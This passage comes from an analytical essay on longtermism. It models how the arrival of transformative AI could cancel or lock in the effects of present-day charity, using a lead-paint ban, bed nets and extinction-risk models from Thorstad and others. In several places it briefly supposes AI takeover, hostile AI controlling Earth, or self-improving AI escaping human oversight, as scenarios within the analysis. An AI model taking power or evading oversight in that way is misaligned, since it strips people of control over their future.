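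Lock-in requires that the long-run outcome was uncertain beforehand, which matters for anyone hoping to change that outcome. If every country was certain to ban lead paint eventually and never to repeal the ban, a world with universal bans would be an attractor state. Reaching it would not be lock-in, because that outcome was never in doubt. A campaign could make the bans happen sooner but could not change the long-run outcome.

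Finnveden and colleagues list several views of the long-run future, which can be restated in terms of attractors. Humanity may be almost certain to die out, evolution may push all intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or moral reflection may lead everyone to the same goal. Each of these views implies a single attractor, which the world will reach whatever we do. Another view is that the choices of intelligent beings will always be unpredictable, so there is no attractor. They defend the view that civilisation could settle into many different stable forms depending on what happens early on, which is the only case where there is something important to choose between. They grant that there are reasonable arguments for each of the single-attractor views.

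A society can also be locked in while it keeps changing. Finnveden and colleagues think a very stable institution could preserve, among other goals, the goal of making all future collective decisions democratically. Under such an institution, voters could still change the tax system, redraw borders, adopt new technologies and abandon old customs. Society would be confined to states in which decisions are democratic, but there are so many of these that it could keep changing indefinitely.

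A ban on lead paint would have no special protection in this society. A majority could repeal it next year, and a country without a ban could adopt one. So a donor who hears that AI will lock in the future needs to know which features it will lock in. Even if the voting system were permanent, the effect of the grant might still fade at the usual rate.

### Attractors as low exit rates

In terms of hazard rates, an attractor is a state with a very low exit rate, meaning that the world is very unlikely to leave it in any given year. The difference an action makes fades at the sum of two exit rates, one for the state it aims at and one for the alternative. In the paint ban example, these were the rates of repeal and adoption.

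Suppose a world government could have either a good or a bad constitution, and that each, once adopted, has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of being replaced by the other. An action that makes the good one more likely has an effect that lasts 50,000 years on average. If the bad constitution instead has a 1 per cent chance per year of being replaced by the good one, the effect lasts only about 100 years, however secure the good constitution is. People who wanted the good constitution would welcome this change, but their efforts to get it adopted would matter far less.

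The calculation assumes that leaving the bad constitution means entering the good one. If a bad constitution collapses into another that is equally bad, its exit rate is a poor guide to how long the action matters. That depends on how quickly the world without the action becomes as good as the world with it.

The same sum applies to extinction. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate that, if natural dangers were the only ones, humanity could expect to last at least 87,000 years. That implies an exit rate from survival of at most about 0.001 per cent a year. The rate of replacement after extinction is probably far lower, so the effect of preventing extinction fades almost entirely because humanity might die out later from some other cause. If human-made dangers permanently raised that chance to 0.7 per cent a year, the pessimistic figure that Tarsney discusses, preventing one extinction would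 add only about 140 years on average.

Thorstad argues that people who want to prevent catastrophes face a dilemma. If the risks are high, stopping one catastrophe is worth less than it seems, because another is likely to happen anyway. If the risks are low, it is hard to find a catastrophe to stop. A "time of perils", in which risk is high now but falls later, would avoid the dilemma, but only for someone who can justify expecting that fall.

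### Why speeding up progress is different

Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 paper also considers speeding up progress, for example by inventing a useful technology a year early. Tarsney leaves such speed-ups out of his model, and they don't fit the attractor argument either, because the world would still reach the same state, only sooner.

The gain from advancing progress by one year equals the value of the last year of history minus the value of the first. Suppose life on Earth is worth 100 units this year, rises in value by 10 units a year for fifty years, then stays at 600 until civilisation ends on a fixed date. Advancing progress by one year adds 10 units in each of the fifty years, or 500 in total, which is 600 − 100. After that, each year is worth 600 with or without the advance, so the gain is 500 whether the plateau lasts a century or a million years.

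The gain can still be very large if the plateau is high. If 10^17 people with lives ten times as good as ours are alive at the end, one more year in that condition is worth over 100,000 times the whole lives of everyone alive today. But the extra year exists only if progress doesn't affect the date of the end. If faster progress also brings the end forward by a year, the gain disappears and history loses a year like the present one, which is a loss of 100 units in the example above. The 2021 version leaves out this discussion. Faster progress could have an effect of the attractor kind if it changed which stable state the world reached, but its value would then come from that change and could be positive or negative.

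### How rare are lasting options?

Thorstad argues that few of the decisions people face include an option whose expected long-run benefits are larger than the short-run benefits of any alternative, though he doesn't deny that some actions could shape the distant future. He gives three reasons, which apply to different parts of the attractor argument.

The first concerns fading. Thorstad suggests that for most actions, large long-run effects are so improbable that they add little to the expected value. He cites economists' research on whether historical shocks have lasting effects. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the most heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly from the least bombed in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some studies do find longer effects, such as lower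 social trust in the African regions hit hardest by the slave trade. Thorstad replies that these findings are few, that many are disputed, and that the events usually had short-term effects of comparable importance.

The recovery of the bombed cities looks like movement towards an attractor. Whatever determined Hiroshima's size before the war seems to have pulled the city back towards that size afterwards, so the effect of the bomb faded. An attractor can make an action's effect last only if the action could lead to at least two different stable states, and these cities seem to have had only one.

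Thorstad's second reason is that good and bad possibilities cancel out. He calls this "washing out", though Greaves and MacAskill use the phrase for fading. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, or that founder's chief opponent. Someone trying to steer the world towards a good attractor may also push it the other way. He cites the $30 million or more that effective altruists, donors in a movement to do the most good, put into the AI company OpenAI, hoping to make the industry safer. He writes that they may turn out to have funded a company that will develop dangerous systems.

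Finally, decision-makers can choose only among options they know about. There may be seventeen children whose sight, if saved on particular days, would change the course of history, but no donor to a blindness charity could identify them. Thorstad accepts that the asteroid survey may avoid all three problems, because extinction is permanent, astronomers can forecast impacts well, and the technology was already known. He doubts that the same is true of engineered pandemics or AI.

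Another objection is that attractors other than extinction have been posited but never observed. Every past government has changed or fallen, and nobody has seen an institution last for a million years. Greaves and MacAskill give a partial answer in their 2019 paper. They think their argument was less likely to hold for a philanthropist a century or a millennium ago, when no government had surveillance or AI that could prevent revolts. On that view, the lack of historical examples is expected, but history also can't confirm the claim. Finnveden and colleagues say that their own argument is mostly about whether extreme stability is feasible and much less about whether it is likely.

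The post *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* responds to the related worry that nobody can forecast the distant future. It argues that such forecasts may be unnecessary because the world could soon enter some attractor states. This greatly shortens the forecast, but someone still has to judge how stable the state will be. Forethought sets a strict test here, requiring an effect to depend on the path history takes and to persist about as long as extinction would.

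Greaves and MacAskill also answer the point about unknown options, arguing that society could pay for research to find better ones or keep money in a fund until a good opportunity appears. Their critics are right only if every present option has a negligible effect on the far future and it is nearly certain that no better one will ever turn up. Thorstad thinks research helps when a few hours of reading would reveal the missing option, but is less hopeful about options that are harder to discover.

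The two sides disagree less than these exchanges suggest. In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill limited their claim to the most important decisions that people face today, and Greaves and Tarsney accept that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. Those arguments don't show that a grant to support a law banning lead paint is one of the exceptional decisions to which longtermism applies. It would be one only if the arrival of AI made it much harder both to end a ban and to introduce one.

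## Whether the arrival of AI cancels earlier effects, fixes later ones, or both

Whether AI cancels earlier effects and whether it makes later conditions permanent are separate questions that need separate tests. Permanent laws help a donor who campaigned for a paint ban only if the ban is still in force when laws become permanent. Suppose AI systems take over the work of government in 2036, write one building code for every country and enforce it for ten thousand years. The world has then entered an attractor state, but the donor's campaign had no influence on which one.

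### Two tests

The carry-through test is whether the chance that S holds after the AI transition depends on whether S held just before it. Suppose the donor thinks that a country with a ban just before the transition has a 90 per cent chance of having one afterwards, while a country without a ban has a 30 per cent chance. The difference, 0.6, is here called the carry-through share, or τ (tau), though the name is not standard. With a share of 0.6, 12 of the 20 percentage points that the grant added would remain.

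The ban can survive even when τ is 0. If both countries have a 90 per cent chance of a ban after the transition, the ban is very likely to last, but the transition has still nullified the grant's effect, because the country without the campaign is just as likely to have one. τ can also be negative. If a new regime repeals the old government's laws on principle, a country with a ban might have a 20 per cent chance of one afterwards, against 50 per cent for a country that had never taken up the question. τ is then −0.3, and the campaign has made a ban less likely.

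The calculation is simpler for human survival. If a pandemic wiped out humanity in 2030, the chance of human survival after an AI transition would be zero, so τ is the chance that humanity survives the transition. Someone who thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone should use a τ of 0.9 for work that prevents such a pandemic.

The stability test measures how likely the world is, in each year after the transition, to move from S to not-S or back. Both probabilities must be very low, because the difference a ban makes fades at a rate equal to the sum of the repeal and adoption rates. How low they must be depends on how far ahead one is looking. Forethought similarly argues that no clear line separates lock-in from weaker kinds of lasting influence.

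The two tests give four combinations:

| What the transition does | τ | Chance of change afterwards | Example for the paint ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels only | Near 0 | Ordinary | Old states dissolve, and their successors write new codes and keep revising them |
| Cancels and fixes | Near 0 | Very low | A world authority replaces every code with its own and keeps it for millennia |
| Fixes only | Near 1 | Very low | AI systems enforce each country's existing laws for millennia |
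| Neither | Near 1 | Ordinary | Laws stay on the books, and parliaments go on amending them |

Many real effects will survive in part and fall between the rows.

The paint grant is worth the same in both cancelling cases, since its benefits stop at the transition. The value of other work differs between the two cases. A campaigner who gets a ban into the first draft of the world authority's code has achieved far more than one who lobbies a successor state that will revise its laws within a decade. So AI may both erase the effects of today's charity and lock in the future.

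### How the answer depends on the description of S

Whether the arrival of transformative AI cancels or preserves an intervention's effects depends on the intervention and on how one describes the state it is meant to bring about.

AI takeover is the clearest case, because Tarsney's S, the existence of an intelligent civilisation, would survive it. Suppose someone prevents the 2030 pandemic and there is, for illustration, a 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover later. Under Tarsney's description of S, the takeover is not a nullifying event, and τ is 1 if we ignore the chance that another species would have replaced humans. If S is instead "humans govern themselves", the takeover is a negative nullifying event and τ is 0.8.

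The good done by preventing the pandemic is the same whichever description one uses. Suppose a year of human-run civilisation is worth 100 units and a year of AI-run civilisation is worth 30. Compared with an empty world, the pandemic work is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 30 = 86 units for each year after the transition. Tarsney's description gives this answer if a year of S is valued at the average, 86. Valuing every year of S at 100 ignores the possibility of takeover. The narrower description gives 80, because an AI-run world and an empty one both count as not-S and so get the same value. The two descriptions agree only if an AI-run civilisation is worth nothing.

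*Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests that anyone who expects AI to go well should be much less excited about deworming, because AI would bring extremely rapid growth. Deworming is meant to improve people's economic position over a number of years. If everyone becomes rich in the meantime, so do children who were never treated. The growth is then a positive nullifying event, and τ for the income gain is close to 0.

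Bed nets are different because they save lives. A two-year-old saved in 2028 would be ten at a transition in 2036, with most of a normal lifespan still to come, while a child who died in 2028 would still be dead. If S is "this child is alive", τ is the child's chance of living through the transition. If S is "malaria is rare in this district", a vaccine developed by AI could bring τ down to 0. The first description is the right one for valuing nets, since their purpose is to save children. In *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas*, someone who works for the Against Malaria Foundation writes that forecasts of advanced AI don't matter to their day-to-day work because such systems don't yet help make net distribution more efficient. The case for nets may also not depend much on when AI arrives because the children they save can live through the transition, provided AI doesn't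 kill them.

The description of S can be too loose as well as too narrow. Forethought thinks the founders of the United States may have caused some of their values to last for an extremely long time, if the country wins the race to superintelligence and the new order includes AI-enforced institutions built on liberal ideas. Those values have already lasted more than 250 years "in modified but recognisable form". If S were the exact text of the 1789 constitution, it would have failed long before AI, since Americans have amended it 27 times. If S is "the most powerful country protects individual liberty", it might last through the arrival of AI. Forethought warns that too permissive a standard counts cases that are not lock-in, while too strict a standard excludes societies confined to a narrow range of changing paths, such as a repeating cycle of boom and bust.

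A donor could therefore reach almost any τ by rewording S. Using S to describe what matters for its own sake guards against this. For the paint campaign, that is probably the amount of lead in children's blood, and the law is a means of reducing it. If builders after the transition stop using paint that could contain lead, the law may stay in force for centuries without protecting anyone.

### Work that changes the transition itself

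Tarsney assumes that nullifying events are exogenous, meaning equally likely whatever the agent does. This is accurate enough for the paint grant, because whether one country bans lead paint makes no detectable difference to when advanced AI arrives or who controls it. The assumption fails for work aimed at AI.

Some of that work tries to change the date. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a news report from late 2026, quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to urgently pause the development of advanced AI. Suppose a campaign for a pause delays the transition by a year. If AI would have cancelled the paint ban's effect, the grant's effect now lasts a year longer, which adds 0.2 × 100 = 20 units. Every other project whose effects AI would have ended also gains a year of effect. The campaign's value would be the total value of those extra years minus whatever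 people lose by waiting a year for AI's benefits. A model that takes the arrival date as given can't include either the gain or the loss.

Other work is meant to change how the transition goes. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress about a century of technological progress into less than ten years. They argue that some safeguards, such as agreements to share power after the transition, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. They also want governments to spread data centres and the semiconductor supply chain across democratic countries, so that no small group can take control.

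Suppose S is "no single group holds unchecked power over the world", and a grant to promote such agreements raises the chance of S after the transition from 80 to 81 per cent. S holds today with or without the grant, so just before the transition the grant has made no difference to S that τ could apply to. The model would value the grant at zero, although its effect could be permanent. This is because an exogenous model holds fixed the chances from which τ is calculated, and the grant changes those chances.

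This problem does not appear in Tarsney's own model, because the model starts in 3022 and p already includes anything an action does to the AI transition before then. A model that starts today needs a separate term for effects on the transition.

How much a political reform affects the AI transition can depend on where it happens. Forethought describes how a government able to secure its power for ten years might use them to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and suggests that the point of no return could come before the technology for permanent control exists. On that view, a reform that limits presidential power in the United States or China could affect who controls the first very powerful AI systems. The same reform in a small country with no AI industry would be much closer to exogenous, and it would have to survive the transition,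 as the paint ban would.

### How much this century might settle

Forethought has estimated how much the coming decades could fix. It expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible values are spread around their average, to fall by about a third this century. Most of the fall would come from things other than human extinction or AI taking power from humanity.

Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. The variance would fall by a third if, by 2100, the odds had moved to about 79 to 21 in one direction or the other. An observer in 2100 would then know far more than we do about how things will turn out, but the favoured outcome would still fail to happen about one time in five. Lock-in would be substantial but far from complete. The one-third figure is Forethought's judgement, not the output of a model.

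The estimate is relevant to the stability test but provides little evidence about carry-through. What happens during the transition, such as which country leads or who writes the constitution for an AI-enforced government, could account for the whole fall in variance. In that case, nearly every law passed in the 2020s could have a τ close to 0, even though the world's main features had become much harder to change.

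Meta's chief AI officer made a similar claim in late 2026. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that superintelligence is arriving and that humanity's actions over the next year will greatly affect the world that follows. He also urged the industry to question whether superintelligence is inevitable. If the next year matters that much, the people most likely to have lasting effects are those who can influence AI companies and governments now, rather than those running the paint campaign.

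### Unpredictable effects

Some writers on AI who have advised an animal-welfare group expect advanced AI to bring a "paradigm shift", after which today's methods of helping animals mostly stop working. In their example, a restaurant chain's pledge to buy only cage-free eggs depends on the company existing, on customers caring and on hens laying the eggs that people eat, and AI could remove any of these. They advise counting almost no benefit after the shift, in effect setting τ to 0, unless there is a specific reason to expect one.

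They don't think the transition to transformative AI will cancel everything. If a law requires a government to buy surplus farm produce and AI systems keep enforcing it, animals could remain on farms long after anyone wanted the meat. So the transition might cancel most of what animal advocates have achieved while making a few laws, including harmful ones, very hard to undo.

There are reasons to doubt that τ should start at 0. If the change takes ten years, most adults who live through it will have formed their tastes and loyalties beforehand. Old procedures may also last through a crisis because nobody has had time to replace them. To show how slowly institutions move, MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the American regulator's meeting on authorising the Pfizer vaccine, which took place almost a month after the trial results. The delay may be partly due to a rule, written before the pandemic,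 that requires at least 15 days' public notice.

The argument for a default of 0 rests partly on unpredictability, but an effect can exist even if nobody can predict it. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that superhuman machine intelligence would force us to discard our old models of the world. *Is This the Singularity?*, a 2026 essay that discusses Vinge's prediction, holds that what the new world is like depends on the choices we make about AI now. Both claims can be true, because the world after the transition might depend heavily on what came before in ways that nobody today can work out.

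For a donor, either situation can produce a τ of 0. Suppose a strong paint law is equally likely to carry over (τ = 0.6) or provoke a backlash (τ = −0.6). The average is 0, even though the law certainly matters afterwards. Tarsney's formula works with either the real chances, which in this example give a τ far from 0, or the chances that the donor's evidence supports, which give a τ of 0. But the two situations call for different responses. If the law truly makes no difference after the transition, the donor can only look for something else to fund. If its effect is merely unknown, research into how laws fare in upheavals could show whether the grant's expected long-run effect is good or bad.

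### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to be neither a cancelling event nor the start of a permanent order. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They argue that transformative effects on the economy will take decades, because inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt those products each take time. They expect people and organisations to stay in control throughout, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. They reject the idea of a sudden take-off and stress that existing institutions will shape what happens.

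On this view, τ for the paint ban is close to 1 and the ban faces ordinary risks of repeal afterwards. There may be no particular date at which a nullifying event would occur. In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, Narayanan and Kapoor summarise one from May 2025 as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. The donor could then keep using roughly the 2 per cent yearly hazard, perhaps raised a little because technical change makes laws obsolete faster. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean predictable.

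Narayanan and Kapoor present this position as the median outcome, without giving probabilities, and say they don't know what comes after the world they describe. The position is therefore informative about a ban that might last fifty years, but it provides almost no information about whether a state could last a million years. It is also compatible with AI being transformative in Karnofsky's sense, because a transition as large as the industrial revolution can take decades.

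The computer scientist Cal Newport reaches a similar practical conclusion by another route. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that AI companies have no idea how to build superintelligence and that enlarging today's language models won't be nearly enough. His argument concerns whether the most extreme kind of transition will arrive, not what would happen to a paint ban if it did, so a donor persuaded by it should lower the arrival hazard and keep τ unchanged.

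People who agree about what AI will be able to do can still disagree about whether its arrival will cancel earlier effects, fix later ones, or both. Two people could both expect AI to outperform humans at everything, but one might expect it to enforce existing constitutions and the other to abolish them. Capability still matters, because AI that can't replace officials or soldiers can hardly enforce a constitution for millennia. According to theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, the one remaining fundamental disagreement is whether AI can do everything a human can do, but better. *The Three AI Pills* likewise traces most sincere disagreements about AI to different expectations of what future systems will be able to do.

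In September 2026 Anthropic published a chart that grades how far AI has automated the company's research, with the highest grade still at zero. Narayanan replied that even complete automation of tasks in most cognitive jobs would bring no sudden break, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. In software, he noted, many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He makes an exception for a closed loop in which AI improves itself with too few points at which people can intervene, since that could end human control.

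The early evidence on this is disputed. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by a writer who works at OpenAI, reports a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Sceptics replied that Anthropic had redacted much of the data and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster. Even a doubling of pace would fall short of the closed loop that worries Narayanan, because people are still in charge.

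Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, proposes a similar sign of a real break: AI systems that materially improve their own training without human oversight. Another of his signs, closer to the donor's problem, is how well law, education and labour markets keep up. If they adapt within years, continuity prevails, but if change overwhelms them within months, a break becomes more likely. He finds no true singularity in history, as societies absorbed printing, the industrial revolution and nuclear weapons through new norms and institutions. That record is some reason to expect that people will be able to govern AI, but it is weaker evidence that older laws will survive, because a government might cope well with AI by rewriting its building codes from scratch.

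## A nullification rate that changes when AI arrives

A government that rewrites its building codes during the AI transition might then leave them alone for centuries, or it might keep rewriting them every few years. Tarsney's formula can't represent this difference because it uses a single nullification rate, r, for all future time. To account for AI, a donor needs one rate for the years before the transition, another for the years after it, and an estimate of how much of the effect survives the transition itself.

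The formula derived below is an illustration. It joins Tarsney's model to published models of extinction risk in which the danger falls after a perilous period, but it does not appear in any of them. It has these inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Rise in the probability of S that the action brings about | 1 |
| r1 | Nullifying events per year before the transition | 0.02 |
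| h | Arrival hazard, the yearly chance that the transition begins | 0.1 |
| τ | Carry-through share | varies |
| r2 | Nullifying events per year after the transition | 0.02 |
| v1, v2 | Yearly value of S over not-S, before and after | 1 |

With p, v1 and v2 set to 1, the results are in years of full effect. The lead-paint grant has a p of 0.2 and is worth 100 units a year, so each year of full effect is worth 20 units to the donor.

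### Deriving the formula

In year t, the world is still in its pre-AI condition and the action still matters only if neither AI nor a nullifying event has come. The chance of that is e^(−ht) × e^(−r1t), or e^(−(r1 + h)t). Added up over all future years, this comes to 1/(r1 + h), so the years before AI are worth

p × v1/(r1 + h)

At 2 per cent and 10 per cent, that is 1/0.12, or about 8.3 years.

The effect reaches the transition only if AI arrives before a nullifying event does. When two events compete at constant rates, the chance that one of them comes first is its own rate divided by the sum of both, here h/(r1 + h), or 83 per cent. A share τ of the difference then survives the transition. What survives lasts 1/r2 years on average, and each year is worth v2. The years after AI are therefore worth

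p × h/(r1 + h) × τ × v2/r2

Adding the two parts gives

EV = p/(r1 + h) × (v1 + τ × h × v2/r2)

If AI changes nothing, τ is 1 and r2 stays at 0.02. The formula then gives an expected duration of 8.3 × (1 + 5) = 50 years, which matches the constant-rate model's 1/0.02, and the grant is worth 1,000 units. If AI cancels everything, τ is 0, the expected duration is only 8.3 years, and the grant is worth about 167 units. With the donor's guess of τ = 0.6 for the paint ban, the expected duration is 33 years and the grant is worth 667 units.

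A negative τ can make the project harmful overall, because the harm after the transition can outweigh the good done before it. At τ = −0.3, the figure used earlier for a regime that repeals old laws on principle, the formula gives about −4 years.

The constant hazard gives AI the same chance of arriving each year until it does. This assumption changes the results only modestly. If AI were certain to arrive in exactly ten years, the pre-AI part would be worth 9.1 years instead of 8.3, and the chance of the effect lasting until the transition would be 82 per cent instead of 83.

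### How much has to survive

The two parts of the formula are equal when τ × h × v2/r2 equals v1. The break-even carry-through share is therefore

τ = r2 × v1/(h × v2)

Above this share, most of the action's value comes after the transition. The break-even share doesn't depend on r1 because a nullifying event before AI destroys both parts alike. It is 0.2 if r2 stays at 0.02, and 0.00001 if r2 falls to one in a million. In the second case, a donor who thinks even a thousandth of the ban's effect will survive the transition should expect nearly all of the grant's value to come after AI.

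That result assumes that a year of the ban is worth as much after AI arrives as before. If builders had almost stopped using lead paint anyway, so that v2 was a thousandth of v1, the break-even share would rise to 0.01.

A different threshold determines whether an earlier transition makes the grant worth more or less. When AI arrives, the effect's expected remaining value changes from v1/r1 to τ × v2/r2. If the yearly values are equal and r2 equals r1, any loss at the transition makes the grant worth more if AI comes later. If r2 is instead one in a million, the grant is worth more if AI comes sooner, as long as τ is above 0.00005. This comparison covers only the value of the grant, not whether early AI would be good for the world.

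A donor who is unsure about τ and r2 has to average the ratio τ/r2, not each number separately. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, parliaments carry on as before, so τ is 1, r2 is 0.02 and the ratio is 50. In the other, a world authority replaces every building code and keeps its own for a million years, so τ is 0, r2 is one in a million and the ratio is 0. The average ratio is 25. Multiplying the average τ by the average of 1/r2 would give about 250,000, because it counts half of the ban's effect as surviving in the future where the ban was abolished.

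### A transition that takes years

The formula treats the transition as an instant, though it might take years. Suppose it lasts five years, with nullifying events happening at a rate of 0.3 a year. The share of the difference that survives is then e^(−0.3 × 5), which is about 0.22.

Only the product of the rate and the duration matters for τ, so fifteen years at 0.1 a year would give the same share. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress about a century of technological progress into less than ten years, which suggests one way to choose the product. If laws become obsolete in step with technology, the transition would contain a century's worth of ordinary nullifying events, or 100 × 0.02 = 2, and τ would be e^(−2), about 0.14. But legislatures may be too slow to rewrite much in ten years, in which case τ would be higher.

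The ban also does some good during the transition. If its effect lasts until the transition begins, it provides the equivalent of about 2.6 years of full effect over the next five years, with its effect fading at a rate of 0.3 a year. The chance of lasting that long is 83 per cent, so the transition adds about 2.2 expected years to the 8.3 before AI. With r2 at 0.02, this raises the total from 17.6 years to 19.8. If r2 is very low, the addition makes almost no difference to the total.

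Calculating τ this way leaves out reversal, because e^(−rt) never falls below zero. A donor who expects a backlash against old laws has to estimate τ directly.

### Extinction risk and the time of perils

The published models in which the hazard changes are about human extinction. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but not the wisdom to avoid doing so, and must quickly reach "a place of safety". He puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

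Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human existence has the value v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

V(W) = v × (1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four times as much as the present century, and at 0.1 per cent it is worth 999 times as much as the present century.

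Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It lowers the chance of extinction by f × r, and the future it saves is worth v/r, so the action is worth f × v, whatever the level of risk. Halving a 20 per cent risk and halving a 2 per cent risk are therefore each worth half a century of human life. This is the arithmetic behind Thorstad's point that preventing one catastrophe is worth less when others are likely.

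If an action instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism makes it less valuable. Removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundredth as much at a risk of 20 per cent as at 0.2 per cent. Thorstad also considers cases where each century is worth more than the last. At a 20 per cent risk, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 0.5 centuries if value grows linearly and 4.5 if it grows with the square of time. At a 0.2 per cent risk, the figures are 50 and 49,950. If value stays constant, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of a century.

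The time of perils hypothesis changes the result. Risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level, which Thorstad writes as rl. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

V(X) = f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V(safe)

V(safe), the value of a future with the lower risk, is v × (1 − rl)/rl. The first term covers the perilous centuries and can never exceed f × v. The second multiplies the drop in this century's risk by the chance of surviving the remaining perilous centuries and by the value of the safe future. These are Thorstad's results for removing a tenth of a 20 per cent risk, in units of the present century's value:

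| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160.0 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's prose gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1 per cent. His formula and table give 16, and 160 belongs to 0.01 per cent.)

The perilous period has to be short because the chance of surviving it shrinks with each century, and the risk afterwards has to be very low because the length of the safe future depends on it. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, Thorstad (2023) compares a person who faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same risk every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever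 they do, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

In the case with two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1 per cent, the second term is 0.02 × 0.8 × 999, or about 16, where 0.02 corresponds to p in the donor's formula, 0.8 to τ and 999 to v2/r2.

If AI ended the perilous period within this century, N would be 1, and the same action would be worth 20 centuries if the later risk were 0.1 per cent, or two centuries if it were 1 per cent (arithmetic from Thorstad's formula). For someone who expects transformative AI soon and thinks it would end the danger, the period is already short enough, and the remaining dispute is about how low the risk would be afterwards.

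### From extinction to other effects

The structure of these models applies to any effect that has to survive a dangerous period before it can last. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticizes other writers for ignoring background risk, meaning the dangers that an action does not reduce. A donor who treated AI as the only threat to the paint ban would make the same error. Leaving out r1 raises the pre-AI value only from 8.3 years to 10, but leaving out r2 makes the value infinite for any positive τ.

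Thorstad's result that the risk cancels out does not apply to reforms. It depends on p being a fraction of r, because an action against extinction removes part of the same risk that might later undo it. The donor's 20 percentage points come from campaigning and don't grow when the ban becomes more fragile, so a higher nullification rate lowers the value of the reform.

A low risk of extinction is also weak evidence about how long a law makes a difference. Humanity could be almost perfectly safe from extinction and still revise its building codes every ten years. A civilisation can manage pandemics and weapons well without changing how often it repeals or adopts laws.

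The extinction models still set a limit, because the ban stops mattering if humanity dies out. So r2 for the ban can't be lower than the rate of extinction. An r2 of one in a million a year requires an extinction risk of at most 0.01 per cent a century, the bottom row of Thorstad's table. Anyone who finds that level of safety implausible should also reject the break-even share of 0.00001.

### Does the danger fall after AI?

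Thorstad's basic objection to the time of perils resembles Tarsney's doubt that risk will fall. People who give high estimates of risk say that technology has given humanity new ways to destroy itself, and that future technology will be more powerful. To believe in a safe future, they need some reason to think that humanity will soon become far better at managing these dangers. For example, risk would have to fall 200-fold to go from 20 per cent to 0.1 per cent a century.

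Thorstad finds the existing arguments too weak for that. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, for example by becoming more united. Thorstad replies that several nations already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so merging such nations into one would multiply the number of people each government cares about by at most twenty.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a society that allocates its resources optimally will eventually spend enough on safety to drive existential risk towards zero. Thorstad calls this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but notes that consumption causes the danger in Aschenbrenner's model, while most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can deflect them towards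 it. Thorstad does not expect countries to spend optimally either, because safety benefits all of them and each would rather let others pay for it. Settling other planets would protect against natural disasters, but Ord puts natural existential risk at only about one in ten thousand this century, and a few colonists on Mars would offer little protection against a hostile AI that controlled the Earth.

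In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the perilous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage every risk. He says the question needs more space than a paper allows. In his 2022 paper he calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", and in *High risk, low reward* he says only that it is not well supported. Neither judgement covers the possibility that AI ends the perilous period, which matters most to someone who expects transformative AI within ten years.

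Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report from the research institute Rethink Priorities, examines that case. He divides the argument that AI safety work is overwhelmingly valuable into 18 premises, which range from the feasibility of dangerous AI to the moral view that more happy lives are better. Five of them concern the fall in risk. They apply to "aligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals match human values:

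- Aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
- It also prevents anyone from deploying a misaligned AI later.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Nobody with bad intentions ever gains control of AI that obeys its developers.
- No unknown danger appears that neither people nor AI have prepared for.

Bernard raises doubts about each. Attackers might have a lasting advantage over defenders in biotechnology, and the surveillance needed to stop them might be politically unacceptable. AI could speed up arms races and make great-power war harder to prevent. In a reply to a reader, he said the least plausible premise in this group is that there are no unknown dangers.

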